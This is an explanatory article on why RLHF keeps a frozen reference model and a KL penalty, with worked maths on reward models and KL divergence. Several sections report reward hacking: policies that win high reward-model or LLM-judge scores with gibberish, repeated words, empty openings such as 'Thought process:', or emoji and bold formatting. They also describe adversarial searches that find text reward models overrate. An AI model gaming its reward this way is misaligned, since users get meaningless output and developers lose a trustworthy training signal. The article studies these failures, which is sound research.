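# Why RLHF keeps a frozen reference model, and what a language model writes without one

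## What are the policy, the reward model and the reference model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model to produce responses that people prefer. People compare responses to the same prompt, a second neural network learns to predict their choices by giving each response a numerical score, and the language model then learns to write responses that score higher. Researchers first developed the method for simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied it to GPT-2, and it became widely known a few years later through ChatGPT.

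Most versions of RLHF also keep a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning began. Training subtracts a penalty from the score for moving away from that copy, mainly to stop the model from drifting into degenerate text, which scores well but has lost its meaning.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, set out the recipe that later work treats as standard. Its parts are easiest to understand in the order developers build them, because each one starts from something built earlier.

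### Tokens and the probability of a response

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) prints a response in which the word "Been" takes two tokens, "Be" and "en", while "with" takes one. A special token marks the end of the text.

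Given a prompt and whatever text follows it so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate a response, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again, until it draws the end token. The probability of a whole response *y* to a prompt *x* is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

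If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.36. These products shrink quickly as responses get longer. In one set of experiments, Ziegler and colleagues had the model write 24 tokens at a time. If each token has probability 0.5, the whole response has a probability of about 6 in 100 million. Software therefore works with natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For the three-token response, the sum is −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02, the logarithm of 0.36.

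In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. In RLHF, the situation is the prompt, the action is the complete response, and the policy is the language model in training. A table of all these probabilities would be too large to write out, since GPT-2's vocabulary allows more than 10¹¹² different sequences of 24 tokens. But we can draw samples from the policy and compute the exact probability of any sample, and the later stages need only those two operations.

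### Supervised fine-tuning

Pretraining on large amounts of web text produces a model that continues documents. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A pretrained model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because that extends the pattern. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts *x* with good responses *y* and adjust the model π to make those responses more probable. They minimise −log π(*y* | *x*), the same loss as in pretraining, but usually count only the response tokens. After SFT, the model answers that the capital is Paris.

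For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and label outputs, and the SFT dataset held about 13,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on this data for 16 passes. It began to overfit after the first, meaning that its loss on demonstrations outside the training set stopped improving, but further passes raised both the reward model's score and people's ratings of the output. Even at this early stage, matching sample text was a somewhat different goal from pleasing readers. Datasets have since grown, and Lambert says about a million prompts are enough for an excellent starting point.

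SFT trains the model only on example responses, raising the probability of each one. The examples don't indicate which of two passable responses is better or what to avoid, so that information has to come from comparisons.

### The reward model

In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to score texts with absolute numbers, but people had trouble making fine distinctions consistently. Tests on synthetic tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful as scores, so they instead asked people to pick the best of four texts. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of *K* responses contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons.

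The *reward model* is a language model modified to turn these choices into a score. Developers usually take the SFT model and replace its last layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. The network takes a prompt and a complete response and returns *r*(*x*, *y*). Huang and colleagues use the number at the end token and ignore the values at earlier positions, which training does not directly optimize.

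Nobody tells the network what the number should be for any particular response. The training data only record which response of a pair a person chose. The link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength and that the probability of one item beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

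$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training then looks for scores under which the choices that people actually made are as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising, averaged over all pairs, the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

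Some values show how it behaves:

| Score of chosen minus score of rejected | Predicted probability of the human choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

When the network scores a pair in the wrong order, the loss is large and training adjusts the two scores strongly. The slope of the loss has a magnitude of 0.88 at a score difference of −2, but only 0.12 at +2. Pairs that the network already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have little further influence.

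The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, and adding 100 to every score would change no prediction. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0, and Huang and colleagues did the same with human-written summaries. Huang and colleagues also show the scores for several summaries of one Reddit post, written by a man who has developed feelings for a friend. The pretrained model's summary scores −6.7, the SFT model's −3.4, the human-written one −1.7, and one from a model after reinforcement learning 2.9. This last summary scores 6.3 higher than the SFT model's, so the formula predicts that a labeller would choose it over the SFT model's 99.8 per cent of the time.

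The reward model's predictions are rough overall, despite such confidence on a single pair. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons. Reward models trained on their data predicted those labellers' choices 72.4 per cent of the time, and the choices of labellers outside the training data 69.6 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. So the reward model predicts a labeller's choices about as well as another labeller would. It estimates what a particular group of people would choose, and is fitted to the kinds of response those people saw.

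### Reinforcement learning

The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model. In each round of training, a program draws prompts from a dataset, has the policy generate responses, and passes each prompt and its response to the reward model for a score. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. This stage needs no new human labels. For it, InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts that customers had submitted, without example responses.

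"High-scoring" here means high by comparison. For each response the algorithm computes an *advantage*, the score minus the score one would have expected for that prompt. Suppose the policy writes four responses to one prompt, with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6. Their mean is 3, so their advantages are −2, −1, 0 and 3. The basic update moves the parameters in the direction

$$A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

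where θ stands for the parameters, *A* is the advantage, and the gradient is the direction that makes response *y* more probable. The fourth response gets a strong push upwards, the third gets none, and the first two become less likely. Some algorithms estimate the expected score from the other responses to the same prompt, as in this example, and others train a separate network, the value model, to predict it. Either way, the material is whatever the policy happens to write. A response that it never samples receives no score and no direct push.

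InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced. PPO alternates between sampling a batch of responses and making several optimisation passes over that batch. For each sampled token, it takes the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the batch was drawn, and removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2.

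Training repeats this process many times. Huang and colleagues trained the policy on a million sampled summaries of 116,722 Reddit posts, so it summarised each post eight or nine times.

### The reference model and the penalised objective

The *reference model* is a second copy of the starting model, frozen so that the optimiser never changes its parameters. During training it generates no text and only computes probabilities. After the policy writes a response, the reference model processes the same tokens and computes the probability that the starting model would have assigned to them.

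PPO also compares the policy with an earlier version of itself, which is easy to confuse with the reference model. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* describes PPO's clipping as a limit on how much the policy can change in a single update. Clipping measures that change from the policy that produced the current batch, so the starting point changes with every new batch, while the reference model stays fixed throughout training.

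*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as an approximation to a trust region, a zone around the old policy that an update should not leave. The penalty instead grows in proportion to the policy's distance from the reference model, with no boundary, so it needs a measure of distance.

For a single response, that measure is the *log-ratio*: the logarithm of the policy's probability minus the logarithm of the reference model's probability. If the policy gives a response probability 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.125, the log-ratio is

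$$\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.125 = \ln 4 \approx 1.39 \text{ nats}$$

The *nat* is the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat corresponds to a ratio of *e*, about 2.72. The log-ratio is positive if training has made the response more probable and negative if training has made it less probable.

The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average of this log-ratio over responses that the policy itself generates:

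$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Take a prompt with only two possible responses. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy has moved to 0.9 and 0.1. The log-ratios are ln 1.8 = 0.59 and ln 0.2 = −1.61. Weighting each by how often the policy produces that response gives

$$0.9 \times 0.59 + 0.1 \times (-1.61) \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

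Individual log-ratios can be negative, as the second one is here, but their average is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The result also depends on the order of the two models. Swapping their roles and averaging over the reference model's responses gives 0.51 nats for the same pair. KL divergence is therefore not a distance in the strict mathematical sense, although Lambert notes that practitioners often call it one.

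With real responses nobody can sum over every possibility, so training programs estimate the average from the responses they have sampled anyway.

The full objective of RLHF puts the pieces together. Training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

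where *D* is the collection of prompts. The first term is the expected reward and the second is the *KL penalty*. The number β (beta) sets the exchange rate between them, in points of reward per nat. For one response, the same objective amounts to replacing the score *r* with *r* minus β times the log-ratio, which is how Ziegler and colleagues wrote it in 2019. Huang and colleagues used a β of 0.05. At that rate, a response with a score of 2 and a log-ratio of 1.39 nats keeps 1.93 of its 2 points. At a β of 0.5 it would keep 1.31, and at a β of zero it keeps all 2, and the reference model drops out of the objective.

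## What does a model write when only the learned score counts?

In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 with a reward for positive sentiment and no KL penalty, and printed what it wrote.

### Continuing a story for a sentiment score

The policy's task was to continue a passage of fiction. Each prompt was an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from BookCorpus, a collection of books, and the policy added 24 more. The team had already fine-tuned GPT-2 on BookCorpus, so the policy could write passable fiction from the start.

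To study their method under controlled conditions, they wanted a reward that they could compute exactly. They trained a small classifier on Amazon product reviews to predict whether a review is positive, and used its log odds as the reward:

$$r = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here *p* is the classifier's probability that the text is positive. A reward of 0 means a probability of 50 per cent, 4 means 98.2 per cent and 8 means 99.97 per cent. The reward has no upper limit, so a policy already at 98.2 per cent can still double it.

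In some runs, the team used the classifier to simulate a person choosing the best of several continuations, then trained a reward model on those choices. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, a policy trained on the reward model scored nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier.

An appendix compares the starting model with two policies trained without a KL penalty. One excerpt ends "He had given her so much and she", and the samples continue it like this:

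| Training | Continuation |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | "had been unable to give it back." |
| Sentiment reward, no penalty | "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" |
| Sentiment reward and an entropy bonus | "initially initiallyprisingly easilyprisingly Liam! Love this ride instantly tightly" |

Both trained policies reached an average score of about +8.0, which means the classifier was 99.97 per cent sure that their text was positive.

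The appendix gives two samples for each of three excerpts. The policy trained on sentiment alone wrote exactly the same line all six times. In one excerpt, a character wonders whether a man might have missed a flight that exploded. The starting model continued with the suggestion that he "was just on the ground", while the trained policy again produced "easily easily easily!", which was neither grammatical nor related to the prompt.

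The starting model also makes mistakes. One of its samples contains "corset and corset and a blasted corset", so a repeated word alone is weak evidence that reinforcement learning has gone wrong. Six identical answers to three different prompts are much stronger evidence.

The entropy bonus tests whether the problem was only a lack of variety, with the policy repeating one high-scoring line. *Entropy* measures how widely a policy spreads its probability, and equals the average of −log π(*y* | *x*) over the policy's own samples. The bonus rewards a wider spread. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 30 nats, or 1.25 nats for each of the 24 tokens, which is about as much variety as an even choice among three or four tokens at every step. With the bonus, the samples differed from one another, but all six were still gibberish and contained the phrase "Love this ride instantly".

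This result also helps to separate two effects of the KL penalty, because the KL divergence splits into two terms:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -H(\pi) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where *H* is the entropy. The first term falls as the policy's output becomes more varied. The second falls as the policy writes text to which the reference model gives a higher probability. An entropy bonus supplies only the first effect, and at this setting it did not bring back readable English. That leaves the second term, which is the one that needs a reference model.

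With a KL penalty, policies trained on the sentiment reward wrote readable prose. One policy, trained on the classifier, continued a passage about a local politician with "He was a real hero to the people in town." As Ziegler and colleagues let the KL divergence grow, the reward rose and the samples gradually became less natural.

They also made an accidental comparison when training with human labellers. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to write what the labellers liked least. The instructions told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. According to the team, a reversed reward would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training kept pulling the policy towards natural language and the output stayed fluent.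 The team were asleep during the run and found the problem only after it had finished.

Reinforcement learning can also damage prose when the reward is a fixed formula. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), Paulus, Xiong and Socher trained a summariser only to raise ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. It scored highest of their models on two versions of ROUGE, but its summaries were the least readable, often with short, truncated sentences towards the end.

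### Summaries that keep the gist

The sentiment experiment is limited evidence about RLHF because its reward never measured coherence. Even when Ziegler and colleagues used human labellers, they asked them to judge only the style and relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. A reward model trained on judgements of overall quality might do better.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues built a reward model of that kind for summaries of Reddit posts. When they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy against it with an ordinary KL penalty, labellers preferred the policy's summaries to the posters' own 61 per cent of the time. To see how far they could optimise before the reward model's scores became useless, the team then trained a series of policies with different values of β against an earlier version of the reward model.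 They printed eight summaries from a policy that had reached a KL divergence of 250.

In one of the posts, a 28-year-old man in San Jose asks whether he is too old to take up gymnastics. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a web page about the same project, shows three summaries of it. One reads, "Is it too late for me given I live in San Jose CA?" The English is fine, but the reasoning is muddled, since he is worried about his age, not where he lives. The summary from the heavily optimised policy begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and later includes "negatively effecting long term fitness progress both personally and academically thoght wise".

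Phrases from three of the other summaries show the same habits:

| Human-written summary | Heavily optimised policy |
|---|---|
| "My fridge broke in my apartment a month ago" | "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" |
| "People won't stop asking about the old scars on my arms." | "people insistently inquire about old self-harm scars despite tried compromise measures???" |
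| "My roommate has been charging her friend who is staying with us rent" | "roommate stubbornly keeps pocketing roommate rent despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" |

All eight summaries contain three question marks in a row, the phrase "negatively effecting", and the words "dumbass" and "pls". Six also use "stubbornly". Each summary still keeps some details of the post it summarizes. Stiennon and colleagues describe the summaries as low quality and "full of idiosyncrasies", but add that they "still reflect the rough gist of the post".

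This text is only partly degenerate, because a reader can still work out what the landlord did. Nobody could recover the story from "easily easily easily!" The difference probably comes from the reward. The reward model scores a summary together with its post, and it learned from people's comparisons of summaries of the same post, so a summary about something else should score badly. The sentiment classifier had learned only to tell positive text from negative. The team may also have kept a weak penalty, since they produced these policies by varying β.

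Still, a KL divergence of 250 nats is very large for such a short text. Over 48 tokens, roughly the limit in this task, it averages 5.2 nats per token, so the policy makes a typical token about 180 times as probable as the reference model does. When Ziegler and colleagues trained on human judgements of sentiment, they adjusted β to reach 10 nats over 24 tokens, which averages 0.4 nats per token, or a factor of about 1.5.

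These summaries are in one way stronger evidence than the sentiment samples, because the reward model was trained on labellers' choices between whole summaries and still gave high scores to text that such labellers would reject.

### Empty answers that a judge marks correct

Some degenerate text is grammatical. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which the policy answered questions with known answers and a second language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged its responses. The judge received the question, the known answer and the policy's response, and the policy earned a reward of 1 if the judge said yes, the response was correct, and 0 if it said no.

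The run collapsed, with responses shrinking to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence surged. The policy had begun to write only the opening of a solution, such as "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the judge consistently marked these openings correct. When the team tested such phrases directly on one set of questions, the same judge accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 67 per cent of the time.

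A reference model might well give these phrases a fair probability as the beginning of an answer, but they are very improbable as complete answers because the end token comes where the solution would normally start. That one token may account for much of the rise in KL divergence. Any KL penalty in this run was too weak to prevent the collapse, but the run doesn't test what happens when developers remove the penalty.

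Training without a penalty can also go well. Lambert's *Lecture 10* shows logs from a run on OLMo-2-7B, an open language model, with β set to zero. The reward came from a verification function, which checks the answer without a learned reward model. Over about a million responses, the reward climbed, while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated. Lambert calls this a healthy shape. The two runs differ in too many ways to compare cleanly, but they suggest that the outcome depends heavily on which responses score well.

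### How well documented is the string of emojis?

Most descriptions of degenerate text come from practitioners' experience and are less detailed than these experiments. Lambert lists several signs that optimisation has gone too far: repeated text, switches from one language to another, excessive special characters, and mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow but that ends in an extremely wrong answer. He also mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because those tokens happen to raise the reward model's score. In *Lecture 9*, he illustrates repetition with the word "Javascript" over and over. He doesn't give settings or scores for these examples, so they indicate what kinds of text to expect but not how often each occurs.

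Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, explains the problem in his 2025 video lecture *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*. A model learns to write jokes about pelicans, and the jokes improve for a while, but then the top-scoring joke becomes "the the the". Karpathy uses this as an illustration and doesn't report an experiment.

The string of emojis is also best treated as a teaching illustration, because there seems to be no published run that ended in nothing but emojis. Researchers have documented the same kind of failure with other tokens. The example is plausible because an emoji is made of tokens like any other text, so a policy can repeat it just as it can repeat "easily", and special characters are on Lambert's list. Symbols can also earn a reward without any words. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o graded responses made only of punctuation as correct up to 35 per cent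 of the time, though the researchers supplied that punctuation themselves and no policy had learned to write it.

A well-known case that did involve emojis was much milder. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, and it took second place. Lambert describes its answers as long, "emoji-filled" and relentlessly enthusiastic. Meta had tuned this version for the site's voters and released a different one to the public, which later ranked far down the same list. The style of the tuned version was exaggerated, but its answers still made sense and people often preferred them.

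## Why can meaningless text earn a high score?

A reward model computes a score for any sequence of tokens, including ones no person would write, but it is trained only on the kind of text that labellers compared. Reinforcement learning can move the policy's responses away from that kind of text, and the score may then stop tracking quality.

### The comparisons do not fix the score of gibberish

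Labellers usually compare responses written by the SFT model or a similar one, so both responses in a pair are mostly fluent and differ in accuracy, tone or completeness. Two reward models could give identical scores to every response in the dataset, while one scores a string of twenty emojis −10 and the other scores it +10. Their losses would be equal, so the data gives no reason to prefer the first.

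The score of the emoji string then depends on how the network generalises. In Ziegler and colleagues' design, the score starts as a random linear function of the language model's internal representation of the text, and training then adjusts it. Suppose enthusiastic wording predicts labellers' choices, so training gives a positive weight to a feature that tracks enthusiasm. The feature stays within a modest range in real responses, but text made only of enthusiastic tokens may push it far higher. The score would rise with it, even though no labeller ever judged such text.

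Machine learning researchers call this problem *distribution shift*, meaning that the inputs a model receives in use differ from those it learned from. Ziegler and colleagues expected it, so in some runs they kept collecting comparisons of the current policy's output and retrained the reward model 19 times. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers chose the resulting policy 71 per cent of the time over one whose reward model had learned only from the original model's samples. For short continuations of stories, the fresh comparisons made no clear difference. All these runs had a KL penalty, so the shift can matter even when the policy stays fairly close to its starting point.

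In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested how well the training data determine a reward model's score for unusual text. They trained two reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random order of the data. A larger reward model had decided the comparisons, and they used its score, the *gold reward*, as a trusted stand-in for real quality. On ordinary samples from the starting model, disagreement between the two reward models had almost no correlation with the gold reward (−0.05). The team then trained a policy to find responses on which the two disagreed, and on these, larger disagreements went with lower gold rewards (a correlation of −0.70). Two models trained on the same data could therefore give very different scores to the same bad response.

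### The best policy writes only the top-scoring response

An undetermined score would do little harm if something else in the objective favoured fluent text. Without a KL penalty, the objective for a prompt *x* is only the expected reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

This is a weighted average of scores, so it can never exceed the highest one. Moving 1 per cent of the probability from a response that scores 4 to one that scores 5 always adds 0.01 to the average. Such moves can keep raising the average until the top-scoring response has all the probability, or until responses tied for the top score share it. If a clear and accurate answer scores 5.0 and a line of gibberish scores 5.1, the policy with the highest average writes the gibberish every time. The starting model's fluency affects where training begins, but not where the maximum is.

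Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this *distribution collapse* and argue that it is a flaw in the objective itself. Better exploration does not remove it, because the objective has the same maximum even if training samples evenly from every possible sequence. Even if the reward captured human preferences exactly, the best policy would still write only the best response to each prompt. Korbak and colleagues concede that this may be all a user needs for a translation or a summary, but they add that a spread of probabilities also shows how uncertain the model is.

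Collapse onto one response and collapse into gibberish are therefore different problems. The objective alone causes a policy to collapse onto one response, but that response is gibberish only if an error in the reward also gives meaningless text the highest score. Both problems occurred in the policy that answered every prompt with the same "easily easily easily!"

### Optimisation finds the overestimates

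A reward model can score almost all gibberish correctly and still give its highest score to gibberish, because there is so much of it. Suppose good responses score 5, and the scores of meaningless strings are normally distributed with a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 3. Only about 3 in 10 million meaningless strings would reach 5, which is five standard deviations above their mean. But GPT-2 has at least 10¹¹² possible 24-token sequences, so more than 10¹⁰⁵ meaningless ones would score as well as a good response. Real errors don't follow such a neat distribution, so the exact figures mean little. A random sample would probably contain none of these high-scoring meaningless strings, while a search for high scores would select for them.

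Measurements on a strong reward model fit this picture. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. They compared three kinds of text:

| Text | Mean score | Share that beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
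| Gibberish found by reinforcement learning | 43.78 | 100% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. GPT-5's story scored 30.63, while a response full of repeated programming terms such as "BrowserAnimationModule" scored 43.75. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that 13-point gap implies that a person would almost certainly choose the programming terms.

The search had no KL penalty, and the team deliberately steered it outside natural language. So their result shows that high-scoring gibberish exists and that reinforcement learning can find it, but not how often an ordinary training run would produce it.

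Bukharin and colleagues looked for reward model mistakes on text closer to ordinary responses. They trained a policy to write responses that one reward model scored high and another scored low, then asked people to compare each one with an ordinary response. They counted an attack as successful when the first reward model scored the policy's response higher but the human judges preferred the ordinary one.

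| Reward model under attack | A kind of odd response that scored highly | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repeats the prompt | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Has gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Has no punctuation | 79% |

The responses that earned high scores from one reward model mostly failed to do so with the others. This makes it hard to predict what degenerate text will look like in a given run, because training will push the policy toward whatever its own reward model overrates.

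The same experiments are a reason not to assume that gibberish is common. For comparison, the team trained policies in the ordinary way against a single reward model, for three times as many steps as gave the best results. Only 18 to 24 per cent of these policies' responses met the test for a successful attack. In a related experiment with simulated preferences, such policies often still wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. But the longest of these runs lasted 240 steps, so worse text could still appear with more training.

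Filling gaps in the comparisons helped, as we would expect if the gaps cause the mistakes. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the reward model's training data, each with an ordinary response marked as better than an odd one. After two rounds of this, their search no longer succeeded, and policies could train for up to three times as many steps before quality fell. But adding many more pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the odd responses were too similar to one another.

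### How a policy can drift into emojis

Right after SFT, a policy almost never writes a whole string of emojis, so training has almost no chance to reward one directly. The policy can still learn to write one through small steps, if each step is something it already does occasionally and scores a little higher than the last.

Here is an invented example. At the start, 2 per cent of responses end in an emoji, and these score 0.5 higher than otherwise identical responses without one. Suppose that each update multiplies the probability of every response by *e* raised to the power of its score, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The odds of an emoji ending (its probability divided by the probability of any other ending) then grow by a factor of *e*^0.5, or about 1.65, at each update:

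$$\text{odds after } n \text{ updates} = \frac{0.02}{0.98} \times e^{0.5n}$$

| Updates | Responses ending in an emoji |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 8 | 53% |
| 12 | 89% |
| 20 | 99.8% |

An advantage of half a point is enough to make a rare ending nearly universal. The basic update from the first section would start more slowly, because the policy seldom samples such an ending, but it would move the policy in the same direction.

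Now almost every response ends in one emoji, so the policy samples variations on responses that already have one. Suppose it adds a second emoji 2 per cent of the time, and the second is also worth half a point. After 20 more updates, nearly every response ends in two. At this rate the policy writes ten emojis after 200 updates. At the start, the probability of ten in a row would have been 0.02¹⁰, about 1 in 10¹⁷, so even a million samples would almost certainly not have contained such a response. Each new emoji also adds almost 4 nats to the log-ratio, since ln(1/0.02) = 3.9, but the unpenalised objective doesn't include the log-ratio.

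If responses have a fixed maximum length, later emojis replace words. The drift continues as long as an extra emoji adds more to the score than the lost word takes away. A reward model that gave a lower score for a fifth emoji would stop the drift there. But comparisons between fluent responses may include many examples with one emoji and none with fifteen, so the score is least reliable where it would need to fall.

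### Do reward models favour emojis?

The example assumes that the first emoji raises the score. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested this assumption on seven automatic judges in *From Lists to Emojis* (2025). They used several language models to answer prompts from Chatbot Arena and picked answers that contained a particular kind of formatting. They paired each answer with a copy that had only that formatting removed, which gave 200 pairs for each kind. An unbiased judge should choose the formatted version about half the time, counting ties as half a win.

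| Judge | Emoji version wins | Bold version wins |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.25% | 99.25% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.75% | 89.5% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 70.5% | 97% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 55% | 98% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 28% | 77.5% |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | 26.5% | 37.5% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 15% | 95.5% |

Three judges clearly favoured emojis, one was close to neutral, and three usually chose the version without them. The last group includes FsfairX and OffsetBias, the only two ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models in the test, which are the kind that standard RLHF uses. A policy trained against either would probably drop its emojis and might add bold text instead. A policy trained with Skywork-Critic as the judge could easily take the first step of the drift.

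Emojis are also rare in preference data, so few comparisons determine their effect. In about 50,000 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users, 0.73 per cent of the winning responses and 0.62 per cent of the losing ones contained an emoji, or about 360 and 310 responses. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues conclude that people don't favour emojis as GPT-4 does. In the data used to train FsfairX, emojis were slightly less common in winning responses (0.49 per cent) than in losing ones (0.61 per cent).

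A small share of the comparisons can have a large effect. When the team added pairs in which only the winner had a list, which made up 0.7 per cent of the data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51 to 77.5 per cent. The same amount of data favouring bold text raised its preference for bold text from 57.5 to 88 per cent.

They then trained policies against a reward model biased towards both bold text and lists. PPO, which keeps sampling from the changing policy, produced more of this formatting than a method that used a single batch of responses collected at the start. They argue that this happened because a policy can change its formatting much more easily than it can improve its content. They didn't repeat this experiment with emojis, and their test pairs were ordinary answers, not long strings of symbols. So the evidence supports the first step of the drift with some judges,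 but the later steps are extrapolated.

### Why rewarding variety does not help

An entropy bonus looks like a natural remedy for a policy that repeats itself. In the sentiment experiment it produced varied gibberish, and the mathematics explains why. If training maximises the expected reward plus α times the entropy *H*, where α sets the strength of the bonus, the best policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto e^{\,r(x,y)/\alpha}$$

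The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Every response now has some probability, so the policy no longer collapses onto a single response. But a response's probability still depends only on its score, so a meaningless response is as probable as a sensible one with the same score, and there are far more meaningless responses.

Even with an accurate reward model, a policy can produce mostly meaningless text, because meaningless responses far outnumber sensible ones. Suppose that every meaningless response scores 10 points lower than every sensible one, and that there are a billion meaningless responses for each sensible one. When α, the strength of the bonus, is 0.4, about 1 per cent of samples are meaningless. Raising α to 1 leaves only about 1 sensible sample in 45,000.

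Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, saw this kind of change when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, with an entropy bonus and a reward that only checked whether the final answer was correct. A bonus strength of 0.001 caused no problems. At 0.005, entropy rose sharply by the 40th step, the probabilities became nearly uniform over the vocabulary, and the output turned into largely meaningless tokens. Since meaningless text received no reward from the answer check, the bonus must have caused the change. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) also describes a bonus that drove a policy to the uniform distribution, where entropy is highest.

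Large vocabularies make this more likely, because a policy can add a lot of entropy by putting a little probability on improbable tokens. A policy that chooses evenly among four sensible next tokens has an entropy of 1.39 nats. To double that with sensible tokens alone, it would need 16 of them. Spreading 10 per cent of its probability over 150,000 other tokens has almost the same effect, raising the entropy to 2.76 nats, and the policy can do this even where only four tokens make sense.

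The chance of sampling an invalid token grows with the length of the response. *TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines ε as the probability of sampling an invalid token at each step, so the chance that a response of *T* tokens contains none is (1 − ε)^*T*. If ε is 0.1 per cent, 98 per cent of 24-token responses contain no invalid tokens, compared with only 1.7 per cent of 4,096-token responses.

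Their experiments with a small Qwen model showed the same dependence on length. On competition mathematics, a weak bonus improved accuracy when responses were limited to 512 tokens, but every strength they tried reduced it at limits of 4,096 tokens or more. On Countdown, a task of combining given numbers to reach a target, the strongest bonus lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points at a limit of 32 tokens. At 512 tokens, it lowered accuracy from 64 per cent to nearly zero.

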